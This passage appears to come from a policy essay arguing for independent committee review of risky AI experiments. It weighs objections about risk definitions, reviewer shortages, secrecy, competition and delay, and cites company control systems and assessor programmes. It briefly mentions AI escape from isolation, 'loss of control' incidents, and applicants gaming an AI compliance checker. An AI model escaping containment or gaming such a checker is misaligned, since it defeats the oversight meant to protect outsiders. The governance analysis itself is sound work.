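Critics can reply that the invented committee had an easy task because it was given its four findings. Actual law has no agreed test for the risk of an AI experiment. Even one company can use more than one definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on legal thresholds for computing power, while its older Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. The science is also unsettled. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

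A committee can work without a precise measure of risk. The HFEA has licensed embryo research for decades under an imprecise legal test of whether an activity is "necessary or desirable". A safety case could organise the evidence, and Feakins and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Somebody still has to decide how much risk outsiders should bear, and a legislature is better suited to that than a committee of specialists. Without a law, courts may set the standard after an accident. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

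AI experiments can also change every day, too often for the full committee to meet about each change. The committee could instead approve a set of limits and let the team make any changes within them. In the invented test, the team could vary the tasks and instructions, but it would need new approval to connect the network to the internet, run several copies of the model at once, or use a version with further training.

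OpenAI's Control Room suggests how a company could enforce such limits. OpenAI found that its research programs changed too often to hold critical protections, so it built the control into the shared system that produces the models' output. Raj reports that every research job that uses AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case, and that the system checks whether the job still has permission each time it requests model output. This would work well if each safety case were specific, but one that covered "cybersecurity research" in general would permit almost any change.

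There may also be too few qualified reviewers outside the companies. OpenAI's first group of embedded assessors came from only four organisations, and one of them, METR, is carrying out two of the assessments. Other companies will want the same people, who may have divided loyalties if they hope to be hired again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which help with this problem but leave fewer reviewers available.

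One response is to reserve specialists for the tests that need them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could check routine, low-risk studies for compliance and pass complex ones to human committees. Jordan also expected that AI would eventually help review AI research. This could save a lot of time, but applicants would learn to describe their projects in ways that the checker classed as routine. A checker built on a model similar to the one it was assessing might also share its blind spots.

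The shortage does not justify letting companies decide alone, because their own staff may not understand the work either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that human approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system. It found that people were commenting much less often on proposed changes in open-source AI research projects. If AI systems do more of the research and people check less of it, the company's approver may know little more than an outsider. An outsider also needs little inside knowledge to ask who would notice if the isolation failed.

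Companies will worry that a proposal might reveal an unreleased model's abilities to rivals or its weaknesses to attackers. Medicine has already dealt with much of this problem. Jordan notes that drug companies list their trials in public registries while keeping trade secrets. OpenAI has also shown that it can share sensitive material when it chooses to. According to ITPro, its assessors may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

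The argument is now mostly about how much access is enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the access to deepen. A committee with the power to refuse would be in a stronger position than an invited assessor, because it could defer the proposal if a company withheld something that a finding depended on.

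Concerns about competition are harder to answer, because a company that submits its tests for review may lose time to a rival that does not. Current American arrangements do not prevent this. The government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A national law could bind every company in the country, but foreign rivals could still skip review, and no international body exists to bind them.

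Competition from rivals is a better argument against pausing a company's whole programme than against reviewing one test. The hypothetical experiment would occupy a few people for a few weeks, and the company could continue its other work. An escape would harm outsiders just as much even if a rival had been careless first. But if review covered hundreds of tests, the delays would add up, and a company that skipped it would gain a real advantage.

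Safety researchers are likely to object most strongly that review would delay the tests that make AI safer, some of which are risky themselves. While AISI's highest-risk tests were on hold, it could not use them to warn anyone about a new model. Safeguards also cost money, even when nobody has to wait for a committee. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's monitoring at 20%.

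In the invented case, two 30-day reviews and three weeks of revising the scoring would make the company wait almost twelve weeks for a decision. That is too long if it plans to release the model in two months. Some of the delay was worthwhile, because without better scoring the test would have put outsiders at risk and taught the company little about the model. The committee could avoid much of the rest by approving the network, the monitoring and the staff once for a series of tests. It would then need to review only the new model and the new question in the next proposal, unless something in the approved set-up had changed. The committee could also promise an answer within two weeks, as long as missing that deadline did not count as approval.
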